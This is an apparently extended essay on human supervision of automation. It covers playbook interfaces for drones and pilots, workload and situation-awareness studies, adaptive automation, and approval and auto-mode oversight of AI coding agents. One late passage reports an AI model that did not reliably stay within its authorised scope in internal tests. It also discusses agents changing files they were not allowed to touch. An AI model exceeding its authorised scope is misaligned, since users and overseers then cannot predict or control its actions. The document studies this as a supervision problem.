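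Operators who considered the software's suggestions performed better and had a lower workload than those who ignored them and kept replanning on their own initiative. This suggests that working with the planner was easier than working against it, but it does not prove that cooperation lowered anyone's workload, because the operators chose how much to cooperate. Cummings and colleagues found that people with video game experience tended to cooperate more, and these people may also have found the rest of the task easier.

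In the later experiment, 29 people used the same simulation with a dial for setting the time between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or turning the prompts off. Each did three 15-minute missions, which began with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions.

Operators' choices stayed close to the initial setting. Excluding missions in which an operator turned the prompts off, the average interval was about 65 seconds when the mission began at 30 seconds, 70 when it began at 45, and 102 when it began at 120. System performance was still significantly lower in missions that began with more frequent prompts. Clare and colleagues concluded that operators moderated their workload by controlling how often they switched tasks. But a good initial setting mattered because many people never moved far from a poor one.

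These experiments measured workload mainly as the share of time an operator was busy. Clare and colleagues counted an operator as busy while she created search tasks, identified targets, approved weapons, answered messages or compared schedules. This covers most of the instructing and checking but not monitoring, so an operator anxiously following six vehicles on the screen counts as idle. The measure works well for showing that prompts take up time, but it may understate how much work remains when the prompts stop.

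### What pilots prefer and how hard they work

In single-pilot operations, one person would fly an airliner with an autonomous system that takes on some of a second pilot's tasks and responsibilities. The pilot must be able to hand over tasks quickly, especially when something goes wrong. In 2021, Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa asked 20 pilots to evaluate a Playbook interface designed for this, which let the pilot call plays and modify them together with the system.

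The pilots preferred the Playbook interface because it helped them work better with the autonomous system. In interviews, they stressed that the system should communicate in a human-like way to help them make decisions. Tokadlı and colleagues used the pilots' comments to identify communication, coordination, cooperation and cognition as skills that such a system needs.

A preference like this is useful to a designer but doesn't measure workload, because a pilot may like an interface that keeps her involved in decisions even if it takes more effort. People can also find an aid useful and still do worse with it. The participants in NASA's experiment with paired operators gave both the camera tools and the plays an average of 6.75 out of 7 for usefulness, although the tools had nearly halved their success at the most important task.

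#### A ground station for airliners

NASA tested a related idea for staff on the ground who would help reduced crews during emergencies and other unusual events. In a 2016 simulation, the ground operator called a play that matched the event, such as a medical emergency. Calling the play started a program that recommended airports for a diversion and brought up a checklist dividing the tasks between the operator and the automation. The program also showed how much weight it had given to factors such as weather and fuel, and the operator could change these weights with sliders and request new recommendations.

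The sample was small, but operators reported lower workload with this set of tools than without it. They also preferred it, had more confidence in its recommendations and found them more acceptable. However, they took longer to send revised flight plans to the aircraft, even when they had not adjusted the recommendations.

The delay makes the lower workload harder to interpret. Operators may have used the time to read the reasons for a recommendation. If so, they were still doing the work of checking, but it felt easy because the screen presented the reasons well. They may also have worked at a calmer pace, which could lower a workload rating but would be harmful if a passenger needed a hospital. If speed is part of good performance, the simulation did not show that operators performed equally well with less work. It also tested plays together with other tools, including a traffic display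 and voice commands, so plays may not have caused either the lower workload or the delay.

#### Airline pilots in a cockpit simulator

A follow-up study moved the tools to a tablet in a Boeing 737 simulator. Twelve airline pilots each flew six scenarios of 12 to 15 minutes, with problems of varying severity. In three scenarios they had the full tools, including an electronic checklist, the reasons for each recommendation and the sliders. In the other three they had recommendations without reasons and used paper checklists. They could call a play in all six, so the experiment tested only the help they got after calling one.

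With the full tools, the pilots spent 47% of their time looking at the tablet, compared with 34% without them. They spent 10% of their time on paper documents instead of 18%. Much of the reading therefore moved from paper to the tablet, but the pilots took almost exactly as long to deal with each problem. Their workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly either.

The questionnaire is less likely to explain the lack of a difference here. The pilots gave the most severe problems an average NASA-TLX score of about 46, and the others about 33. Since the ratings showed this difference of 13 or 14 points, they would probably have shown a similar difference between the two sets of tools. But with only twelve pilots, the study could have missed a reduction in workload of a few points.

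Pilots who spent a larger share of their time on the full tools reported lower workload. The tools may have helped them, but a pilot who already has the situation under control also has more time to look at a tablet. The link weakened and became only marginally significant once the researchers accounted for the pilots' self-rated situation awareness. Five of the twelve pilots never moved the sliders, so any group average includes people who made little use of the added features.

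The recommendations were also least likely to save work in the worst emergencies. Most pilots accepted the highest-ranked airport when the problem was minor. In the most severe events, only four of the twelve pilots accepted it with the full tools, and four rejected every airport on the list. Without those tools, six accepted it and three rejected every airport. Pilots who rejected every airport still had to find somewhere to land after reading the recommendations.

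## Whether delegating more makes automation harder to predict

The invented ten-decision mission assumes that each decision the operator delegates adds one bit of uncertainty. No published experiment on plays appears to have tested this assumption by asking operators who delegated different amounts what the automation would do next. The experiments measured performance, workload and sometimes situation awareness, which are at best rough indicators of unpredictability.

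The National Academies say more research is needed on how Playbook affects situation awareness and whether it leaves operators "out of the loop", meaning that they no longer follow the automation closely enough to take over from it. They report that users find playbooks easy to understand, even though plays allow a wide range of autonomous behaviour. That is encouraging, but users can understand a play without being able to predict exactly what the automation will do, so the evidence on unpredictability is all indirect.

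### When no play fits

Plays are probably least predictable in situations their designers did not foresee. Miller and his colleagues studied these situations, which they called non-optimal play environments, for the US Army. Their taxonomy of them includes cases where no play exists for what the operator needs and cases where the available plays fit poorly.

A play that fits the task poorly is more likely to surprise the operator than a missing play, because it still looks usable. Suppose a playbook has a play for searching along a road, and the operator has to follow a boat on a river. If she sees that nothing in the playbook will help, she steers the aircraft herself, which is more work but leaves her in little doubt about where it will go. If she instead calls the road play because a road runs beside the river, the aircraft may turn inland with the road and lose the boat.

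Miller's group was concerned about four possible effects on people who are used to plays:

- complacency, or checking the automation too rarely because it usually works
- automation bias, or following the automation despite evidence that it is wrong
- expectation, for instance that a play will work as well as it did last time
- loss of training in doing the task without plays

An operator fails to predict the automation only when she expects it to do the wrong thing. An operator who is out of practice may know exactly what a play will do and still fly badly by hand. A complacent operator could have predicted the inland turn but was not looking.

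In one of the group's three experiments, reported in *Evaluating the Benefits and Potential Costs of Automation Delegation for Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2010), Shaw, Emfield and colleagues had participants supervise three simulated unmanned aircraft, using up to three levels of abstraction to give instructions. The researchers varied the task's difficulty by changing how often something needed attention. They included an unexpected event that the higher-level plays could not handle, so participants had to take manual control.

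Under both light and heavy demands, participants did best when they had the highest-level plays and could also return to manual control. With this setup, they also responded fastest to the event that no play fitted. Access to plays therefore did not make them worse at handling a situation outside the playbook, which the researchers had feared it might.

The fast responses have at least two possible explanations. Participants may have known the plays well enough to see at once that none would work, which would mean the plays were predictable. Or the plays may have saved them so much time on everything else that they noticed the event sooner, in which case the result is weak evidence about predictability. Shaw and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by pausing the simulation just before the event and asking participants what each play would do.

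After one completely unexpected event, participants are on the lookout for another, so the experiment can yield only one useful response per person. A simulator session also cannot show how well people fly by hand after a year of relying on plays. The result is therefore better evidence against complacency and wrong expectations in new users than against the loss of skill in experienced ones.

The National Academies conclude from this research that Playbook reduces workload even in non-optimal play environments. This conclusion does not cover what operators can predict. It is also not independent, because Miller sat on the National Academies committee and the committee cites his own group's paper as support.

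The committee adds that plays reduce workload in "unpredictable" conditions, citing the RoboFlag experiments. In one of these, participants could not predict whether the opposing team would attack or defend, and those with plays won more often and finished sooner. The experiment shows that plays can help people in uncertain conditions, but it did not test whether participants could predict what their own robots would do.

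### What people lose as automation does more

Researchers have studied the effects of increasing automation for much longer than they have studied plays. The most influential summary is a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), the one whose 18 experiments Jamieson and Skraaning examined. It ranks automation by degree, so that a system has a higher degree of automation if it takes over a later stage of the job, such as choosing an action instead of analysing information, or if it has a higher level within the same stage. The results were:

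| Measure | Effect of a higher degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | Clearly better |
| Workload while the automation works | Lower, but less consistently |
| Situation awareness | Worse |
| Performance after the automation fails | Worse |

Onnasch and colleagues found that the drawbacks were most likely to appear when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose what to do. A play normally helps them choose, because the software picks the route and perhaps the aircraft. Software that only recommends a route also helps them choose. If the finding applies to plays, giving the automation "recommend" authority instead of "full" authority may not be enough to keep the operator aware of the situation.

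The National Academies report that people have better situation awareness with intermediate levels of automation than with full automation, but usually not enough to make up for being out of the loop. They expect AI that carries out tasks to a human's specifications to save some work, but say it may need more monitoring, or leave the human out of the loop when it performs unreliably. This is close to Miller and Parasuraman's tradeoff, but it rests partly on the same meta-analysis, so it adds little independent support.

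A 2004 experiment by Kaber and Endsley, which the National Academies cite, fits the triangle less well. They varied both the level of automation and how much of the time people worked under it. The level mainly affected situation awareness, while the time mainly affected workload. If plays work the same way, an operator might reduce her workload with little loss of awareness by using a modest play for more of the mission, without handing over larger decisions. This is only a possibility, because Kaber and Endsley were not testing plays.

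### The dispute over realistic work

Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the same tradeoffs when they tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulation. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis had used students.

Experienced staff might differ from students. They have spent years learning how the plant behaves, so they may notice that a temperature is wrong even if they have not been following the automation. They also work in crews, so a colleague may notice what one operator has missed. A student who learned the task that morning has neither advantage and may depend much more on what the automation displays.

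Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). As the title indicates, they did not dispute that the experiment had found no effect of the degree of automation (DOA), but they denied that it had properly tested the theory. The lumberjack effect is named after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. A proper test requires automation that improves routine performance enough for people to depend on it, followed by a failure that exposes their dependence. If the automation brings no benefit, there is no reason to expect a greater loss when it fails.

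This is a fair defence of the theory, but it makes the theory less useful to designers. A plant manager deciding whether to automate a procedure does not know whether her staff will come to depend on the automation. If the tradeoff appears only when they do, she cannot predict it from the degree of automation alone.

A study that simulated engine and heading-control failures in an unmanned aircraft also found no support for the prediction that people using higher levels of automation would be more complacent or less vigilant. Hearing the aircraft helped participants respond to engine failures, but not to heading-control failures. How soon an operator notices a failure may therefore depend partly on whether the control station gives her a signal that is hard to miss.

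Despite these results, the tradeoff remains the standard account. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers to see what offices could learn from automation research. They write that higher levels of automation reduce perceived workload but may lower situation awareness and lead people to miss more failures. All 52 papers came from one journal, *Human Factors*, and the review sorts their findings by theme without counting how many experiments found each effect. It shows that the tradeoff is widely accepted in the field, but it cannot settle whether Jamieson and Skraaning are right.

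### Why handling failures badly is a different problem

More automation can make people worse at handling failures while making the automation itself more predictable, so a decline in people's ability to handle failures does not prove that the automation has become less predictable.

Suppose an operator knows that her software fails on one mission in ten. By Shannon's formula, she has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether it will fail on the next mission. If a better version fails on one mission in a hundred, her uncertainty falls to 0.08 bits, so the software is easier to predict. But each failure is more surprising. The surprise of an event with probability *p* is −log₂ *p*, so a failure carries 3.3 bits of surprise in the old version and 6.6 bits in the new one.

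The improved software may therefore be more predictable on almost every day but leave her less prepared on the day it fails. The National Academies quote a similar idea from Endsley, the "automation conundrum", which holds that the more reliable and robust automation is, the less likely its operators are to know the critical information and be able to take over. The new version would therefore score worse in an experiment that measured only responses to a failure, but better in one that collected predictions throughout.

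How well an operator handles a failure depends on more than whether she predicted it. She may know that an aircraft will lose its radio link behind a hill, but have too little practice to fly it home once the link returns. If an engine fault takes her by surprise but the aircraft is high enough to glide for ten minutes, she may still have time to work out what has happened and land it safely.

Automation can also be unpredictable when nothing fails, as with the planner whose operator could not foresee its excellent plans. The failure scores that Onnasch and colleagues combined would not capture this kind of unpredictability. Their results on situation awareness are more relevant, but an overall awareness score is still only a proxy for how well operators can predict the automation.

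Some failures do go badly because people predicted wrongly. Vu and colleagues describe how automation has grown more independent and complex, so that people have gaps and misconceptions in their understanding of it and are surprised by what it does. People may also expect too much of it, and then perform worse because they did not expect to deal with failures. Such people are confident but wrong, so only comparing their predictions with what happened would reveal the problem.

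Vu and colleagues also cite research that found understanding a technology matters more in real situations than its reliability or competence. If so, training operators to predict the software might sometimes help them more than slightly improving the software. Testing this for plays would require an experiment that measured operators' predictions separately from performance during failures.

### Whether transparency reduces uncertainty for free

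A designer might try to avoid the tradeoff by showing the operator what the automation intends to do and why. Miller objected that the operator would have to spend time taking in this information. Experiments can test whether doing so takes noticeable effort.

In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Participants responded to proposals from the automation, supervised it, or only monitored it. They conclude that transparency shows promise for improving situation awareness and performance without adding mental workload, but only for people who respond to proposals or supervise. The results also varied with the task, the kind of automation, and how well the designers had built the extra information into the main display.

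Miller's allowance for better design means that the triangle can accommodate this finding. Numbers from the ten-decision mission show what it would involve. Suppose a new display indicates which option the software favours, takes 2 seconds to read for each decision and halves the operator's uncertainty:

| Arrangement | Work | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate ten, old display | 50 s | 10 bits |
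| Delegate five, old display | 175 s | 5 bits |
| Delegate ten, new display | 70 s | 5 bits |

With the old display, she could reduce her uncertainty to 5 bits only by making five decisions herself, which took 25 seconds for each bit removed. She still has to work to reduce uncertainty with the new display, but each bit takes only 4 seconds.

To avoid adding to her workload, transparency also has to save her some work. If the new display cut monitoring from 5 seconds to 3 for each decision, because she no longer had to search the map for the aircraft's next turn, the total would be 50 seconds again. She would then do the same amount of work with half the uncertainty. The pilots in NASA's Boeing 737 simulator got fuller explanations without a significant increase in workload, but they showed no clear gain in situation awareness.

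Workload may also stay the same because people ignore the extra information. Researchers could check this by tracking where participants look and asking them to predict the automation's next action. If participants read the display and predicted better, it would have reduced their uncertainty without adding to their workload. Otherwise, workload may have stayed the same only because they didn't read the display.

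The kind of information operators see also matters. Vu and colleagues describe a study in a nuclear power plant in which operators supervised the automation better when they could see which automated components were running and how those components worked and interacted. A comparable display for an operator of several aircraft might show that one aircraft is waiting for another to leave the area. This would help her predict when the waiting aircraft will move, whereas a longer explanation of how the software chose the route might not.

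A different approach is to have the automation report when it is uncertain. According to Vu and colleagues, communicating uncertainty directly affects workload, visual attention and situation awareness. People who know that the system will alert them to critical situations can concentrate on other tasks and don't need to predict as much. This depends on the software detecting critical situations, which is hardest in conditions its designers did not foresee.

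*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), the report of a US military project, is about the effects of transparency and of handoffs between human and machine. The outcomes listed in its full title are cognitive workload, situation awareness and trust, none of which directly measures predictability.

### Capable AI models that exceed their scope

A transparent display can show an aircraft's planned route because the planning software has already calculated it. It is harder to show in advance what a large AI model will do, since even its developers learn much of this by testing it. For example, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) relays a report that OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

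Whether a model stays within what it is authorized to do is separate from how well it does the work. A model might repair a company's software correctly but also change files it was not allowed to touch. If it always changed the same files, users would learn to expect this and could lock them. A model that exceeds its authority only sometimes is harder to supervise, because users do not know which tasks to check.

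An improvement in one version of a model may not carry over to the next. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. This was the company's assessment of its own product, and it did not guarantee that GPT-6.1, the next model, would do as well. People who were used to GPT-6 would have had to learn how the new model behaved.

In August OpenAI had also paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra because of concerns about what the model could do in cyber attacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) took this as a sign that developers may have to slow work on more capable systems when unexpected behaviour emerges. The two delays show that a developer can be unwilling to release a model it considers capable, but not that capability causes unpredictability, because a capable model also gets harder tasks and wider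 access, either of which could lead to more surprises.

Also, no one compared the same model with more and less delegated to it, which is what Miller and Parasuraman's claim is about. One reason to expect a difference is that a model with more tasks has more chances to go outside its scope. Suppose it stays within scope on 98% of tasks, and each task is independent of the others. The chance that it stays within scope on every task is 82% if a user delegates ten tasks but only 13% if she delegates a hundred, although each task is as predictable as before.

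She would have to check all hundred tasks to find the two or so on which the model exceeded its scope. She could avoid much of this work, and make the model's behaviour more predictable, by giving it access only to the files she expects it to need. But the model would then fail at any task that turned out to need a file she had left out.

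## Who should set the level of delegation

A user who gives an AI model access only to certain files is setting the level of delegation herself. The developer could instead set one limit for all users, or the software could adjust the limit as the work goes on. The same three options exist in aircraft, where the designer can fix the level, the system can change it (adaptive automation), or the operator can change it (adaptable automation).

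If the designer fixes the level of delegation, the operator always knows what it is and spends no time choosing it, but the designer has to guess which level will suit her. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises more than four years of research for the US Air Force Research Laboratory on how one person could supervise several unmanned aircraft. In an early experiment, people took longer to choose routes when the automation did more of the work, because they spent time verifying its imperfect suggestions, so a designer who had fixed a high level to save them time would have slowed them down.

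Developers of AI agents face the same choice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy need not rise with its capability, because the developer can set it as a deliberate choice. A developer could limit a very capable agent to a low level of autonomy, but novices and experts would then both have to work at that level.

### The case for the operator

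Miller and Parasuraman preferred to let the operator choose the level of delegation. Choosing a level makes her think about the situation and what the automation will do, so she stays informed. If the automation changes its own level, she has more to predict, because she also needs to know which decisions are still hers.

Suppose software counts the vehicles in photographs. At a medium level of automation, it waits for the operator's consent before reporting a count. At a high level, it reports the count unless she vetoes it. If the system moves from medium to high while she is looking at a map, she may leave a doubtful count for later, believing the software will wait for her consent. The software then reports the count without her consent. Researchers call this a mode error, an action based on a false belief about the automation's current setting.

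Ruff and Calhoun describe experiments in which participants assigned new photography tasks to aircraft and then re-routed the aircraft to carry them out. Each of these two jobs had a low or high level of automation. Participants finished both jobs faster when the two levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. Similar levels also worked better in a harder version of the experiment. Ruff and Calhoun think people lost track of the settings when the levels differed.

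The researchers set the levels, so the results don't show whether people keep better track of levels they have chosen themselves. Operator control could also be risky, because Miller's delegation space lets an operator give every step of a play its own level, which may create the kind of mixture of levels that slowed these participants down.

### What choosing costs

Choosing a level is also work, and the operator is most likely to need a new level when she is busiest. Suppose photographs start arriving faster than she can deal with them. Each takes her 15 seconds at the current level and would take 8 at a higher one. She needs 20 seconds to notice the problem, choose a level and select it. She then saves 7 seconds per photograph, so she gains time only if at least three more arrive. She also spends those 20 seconds at the start, while the queue is growing.

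An adaptive system would save her 7 seconds from the first photograph. Even if she needed 10 seconds to work out why the software had stopped asking for her consent, she would lose less time than if she had made the change herself. The case for operator control therefore depends on the operator being better informed afterwards, or choosing a better level than the system would, rather than on saving time.

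She can avoid much of this extra work during the flight by deciding beforehand. Before take-off, when she has time to think, she can tell the software to move to the higher level whenever more than five photographs are waiting. She can also predict the change if she remembers the rule and can see how many are waiting.

### Whether changing the level helps

The Air Force laboratory's adaptive system set the level of automation for analysing images according to how well a participant was doing at five kinds of task. It raised the level when performance got worse and could lower it again when performance was good. Participants did better on the image task and on other tasks with this system than with a constant level of automation. They also preferred it and felt that it reduced their workload.

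However, the system raised the level more often than it lowered it, so people tended to stay at a high level. This worried the researchers because participants in an earlier experiment had become complacent at a high level and missed a routing error after a run of correct suggestions. When the researchers made it easier for the level to fall, participants worked at lower levels and still analysed images faster and more accurately than with a constant level.

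Changes in the level of automation may not have to follow performance. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested whether any change of level, whatever triggered it, might help by keeping people's attention. The level changed with performance for one group and with elapsed time for the other. The groups, 24 people in all, did not differ significantly in performance.

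But with only about 12 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, a difference of more than one standard deviation. The level also changed more often in the group whose performance controlled it. Ruff and colleagues recommend a follow-up that pairs participants across the two groups, so that both members of a pair get the same changes.

In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled 35 studies that compared changing levels of delegation with a fixed level or manual control. The table gives the average benefit as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation.

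| Outcome | Average benefit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Better task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Better safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

Readers can't identify the 35 studies behind these averages, because Johnson's reference list has only 22 entries, some of them books and theoretical papers. Two studies that Johnson cites for the workload result are missing from the list. Johnson also pooled studies in which the system changed the level with studies in which the operator did, so the averages are some evidence for changing the level but not evidence about who should change it.

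### The operator compared with the system

The Air Force laboratory compared operator control with system control, using the same participants for both. In some trials, the system set the level of automation for image analysis based on the participants' performance. In others, participants could change the level at any time in a window on the screen.

When participants controlled the level, they did slightly better at a separate change-detection task but took slightly longer to analyse images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating kept people alert to unexpected events, while managing the level took time. These results are consistent with both the benefit and the drawback of letting the operator set the level. But Ruff and Calhoun give no figures for either difference, and detecting changes is not the same as predicting what the automation will do.

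The comparison may also have favoured the operators. The adaptive system reacted to poor performance, and Johnson found that such systems gave the smallest and least consistent benefits. The largest benefits came from systems that reacted to signs of the operator's state, such as high workload. If Johnson is right, an adaptive system of that kind might have matched or beaten operator control.

Johnson also describes experiments by Sauer and colleagues. Under high stress, people who set the level of automation themselves used more active strategies and felt more confident than people whose system changed it for them. In a low-stress setting, no arrangement clearly improved performance on the main task. When the system changed the level in response to poor performance, people sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. Johnson suggests that operators may worry about the system taking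 over whenever they falter, which would add to the demands the automation was meant to reduce.

### Whether operators change level when they get busy

An operator can match the level to the situation only if she changes it. In the Air Force comparison, people's choices closely followed their personalities. Highly extraverted participants chose the highest level, at which the software acted unless they vetoed its recommendation, while less extraverted participants chose a medium level, at which it waited for their consent.

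Both groups had busy and quiet moments, so this pattern suggests that many people settled on a level they liked. It doesn't prove that they stayed there, because Ruff and Calhoun relate the choices to personality, not to how busy people were at the time. Someone with a favourite level might still leave it in an emergency.

Many operators also stayed close to their starting setting in the MIT simulation that let them set how often the planner prompted them. If most operators keep one setting, adaptable automation works much like fixed automation, except that each operator picks her own level. That is useful when operators differ, but it doesn't adjust the balance from moment to moment as Miller and Parasuraman intended.

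People might change levels more often if it took less effort. The Air Force laboratory supported the design of an interface called FLEX-IT, which lets a pilot fly by hand with a throttle and stick, call a play by voice, or use controls in between. One of these, the "noodle", is a flexible line that extends from the aircraft's nose on the map. The pilot bends it with the stick to set the aircraft's path.

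Ruff and Calhoun consider the ratings and comments from nineteen operators of unmanned aircraft promising, including those on how easily the operators could move between levels. In a later evaluation, pilots and video gamers used a version for several aircraft in 90-minute sessions. Their comments showed that it still needed to be more flexible and easier to use.

People usually drew a path with the noodle in less than a minute. Ruff and Calhoun compare this with the time needed to fly the path and estimate that the noodle saves 90% of the operator's attention, so one minute of drawing would replace ten minutes of flying. This assumes that the operator can ignore the aircraft after drawing the path. If she looked at it for 5 seconds in every minute of a ten-minute flight, the saving would fall to about 82%. That is still large, but it comes from having an efficient intermediate level and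 doesn't show that pilots choose that level at the right time.

### Proposals that the operator can refuse

People may also be poor judges of when they need help. An operator who is tired or focused on one aircraft may not notice that the rest of her work is getting worse. The paired operators in NASA's experiment, for example, thought highly of the camera tools that made their results worse.

A system can change the level of delegation without relying on the operator's opinion of her own workload. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists critical events, the operator's performance, physiological signals, models of the operator's thinking, and combinations of these as possible triggers for the change.

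But systems can misjudge workload too. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* describes physiological signals as noisy and variable across people and situations. As a possible compromise, the system could propose a change and let the operator decide.

The same report describes a test of this with 24 US Army aviators. They did four tasks at once in a desktop simulation: watching warning lights, changing radio settings, tracking a target and managing fuel. Software estimated their workload from a model of how much the current tasks interfered with one another. When the estimate crossed an upper limit, the software either automated one of the tasks or turned a switch red to suggest that the pilot do so. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, the software either gave a task back or suggested that the pilot take one back.

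Each pilot did four ten-minute sessions, two with imposed changes and two with proposals. One session of each kind included an extra display that explained the automation. Averaging the results for the two displays gives:

| Measure | Changes imposed | Changes proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Anticipating events (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 61.6 | 60.8 |
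| Time looking at the fuel task while the automation ran it | 26% | 13% |

Pilots understood the situation much better when they made the decision, and the workload measures taken together did not differ significantly between proposals and imposed changes. The researchers had recognised that proposals might add to the pilots' workload, because each one required a decision.

However, one of the questions about understanding was which tasks the automation had recently taken over, and a pilot who handed over those tasks herself can answer it more easily. The result is good evidence that choosing the level keeps people informed about it, but weaker evidence that it keeps them informed about anything else. The test of anticipation adds little evidence about the rest, since one of its questions was when the next workload prompt would appear, which is unrelated to what the automation would do.

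The pilots' eye movements may explain how proposals could require extra decisions without raising workload. Pilots looked at the automated fuel task for about twice as long when the software imposed changes as when it proposed them. Imposed changes may have spared them decisions but given them more to monitor. Alternatively, pilots who had a choice may have handed over the fuel task only when it needed little watching. The researchers interpret the shorter looks as a sign of trust, although the pilots' own ratings of trust did not differ significantly.

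The software could also project workload five seconds ahead because it knew the scenario in advance, which it would not in a real cockpit. Proposals based on a pilot's heart rate might come at worse moments, when she has no attention to spare. The experiment had no sessions in which pilots chose levels without prompting, so it can't show whether proposals improve on leaving the operator alone.

### Approvals and interruptions of AI coding agents

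Claude Code, an AI agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers, provides field evidence on how people set the level of delegation. Its developer, Anthropic, originally set it to ask for approval before each action. Users could turn this off and interrupt the agent as it worked.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when necessary instead of approving every action. In Miller's terms, they move from approval towards override authority.

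This could be because practice makes the agent easier to predict, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and some may just have taken a while to change the default setting. The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked handing over control may have stopped using the agent long before they reached 750 sessions.

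The logs also measure only part of each quantity in the tradeoff. Approvals and interruptions are part of the user's workload, but a user who reads every line as it appears may leave the same record as one who is away. Interruptions are a poor measure of unpredictability, because a user may interrupt the agent even when she can tell exactly what it is about to do. When Anthropic had its model sort the reasons for interruptions, 32% were to provide missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

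Anthropic has some evidence on competency from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the agent was improving at the same time, so the figures can't isolate the effect of delegating more.

The agent also returned some decisions to its users. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. This resembles adaptive automation that lowers its own level when a task gets difficult, although Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

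In August 2026, Anthropic replaced manual approval with auto mode as the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In auto mode, a separate automated check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Here the designer sets the starting level of delegation, the system can change it, and the user can still choose a different mode.

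Anthropic found that users approved 97% of requests. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such behaviour to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most of the commands were probably safe.

A test with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused when the request came early in the session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

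Anthropic ran this test on its own product, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own code. Blocking a high percentage of dangerous commands is also less impressive if the check blocks many safe ones. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that asking people for more approvals can make them consider each one less carefully.

Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Plans may contain more to object to, but people may also find it easier to judge a plan than a single command. If so, a user who spends a minute reading one plan may supervise the agent better than one who approves 60 commands at a second each.
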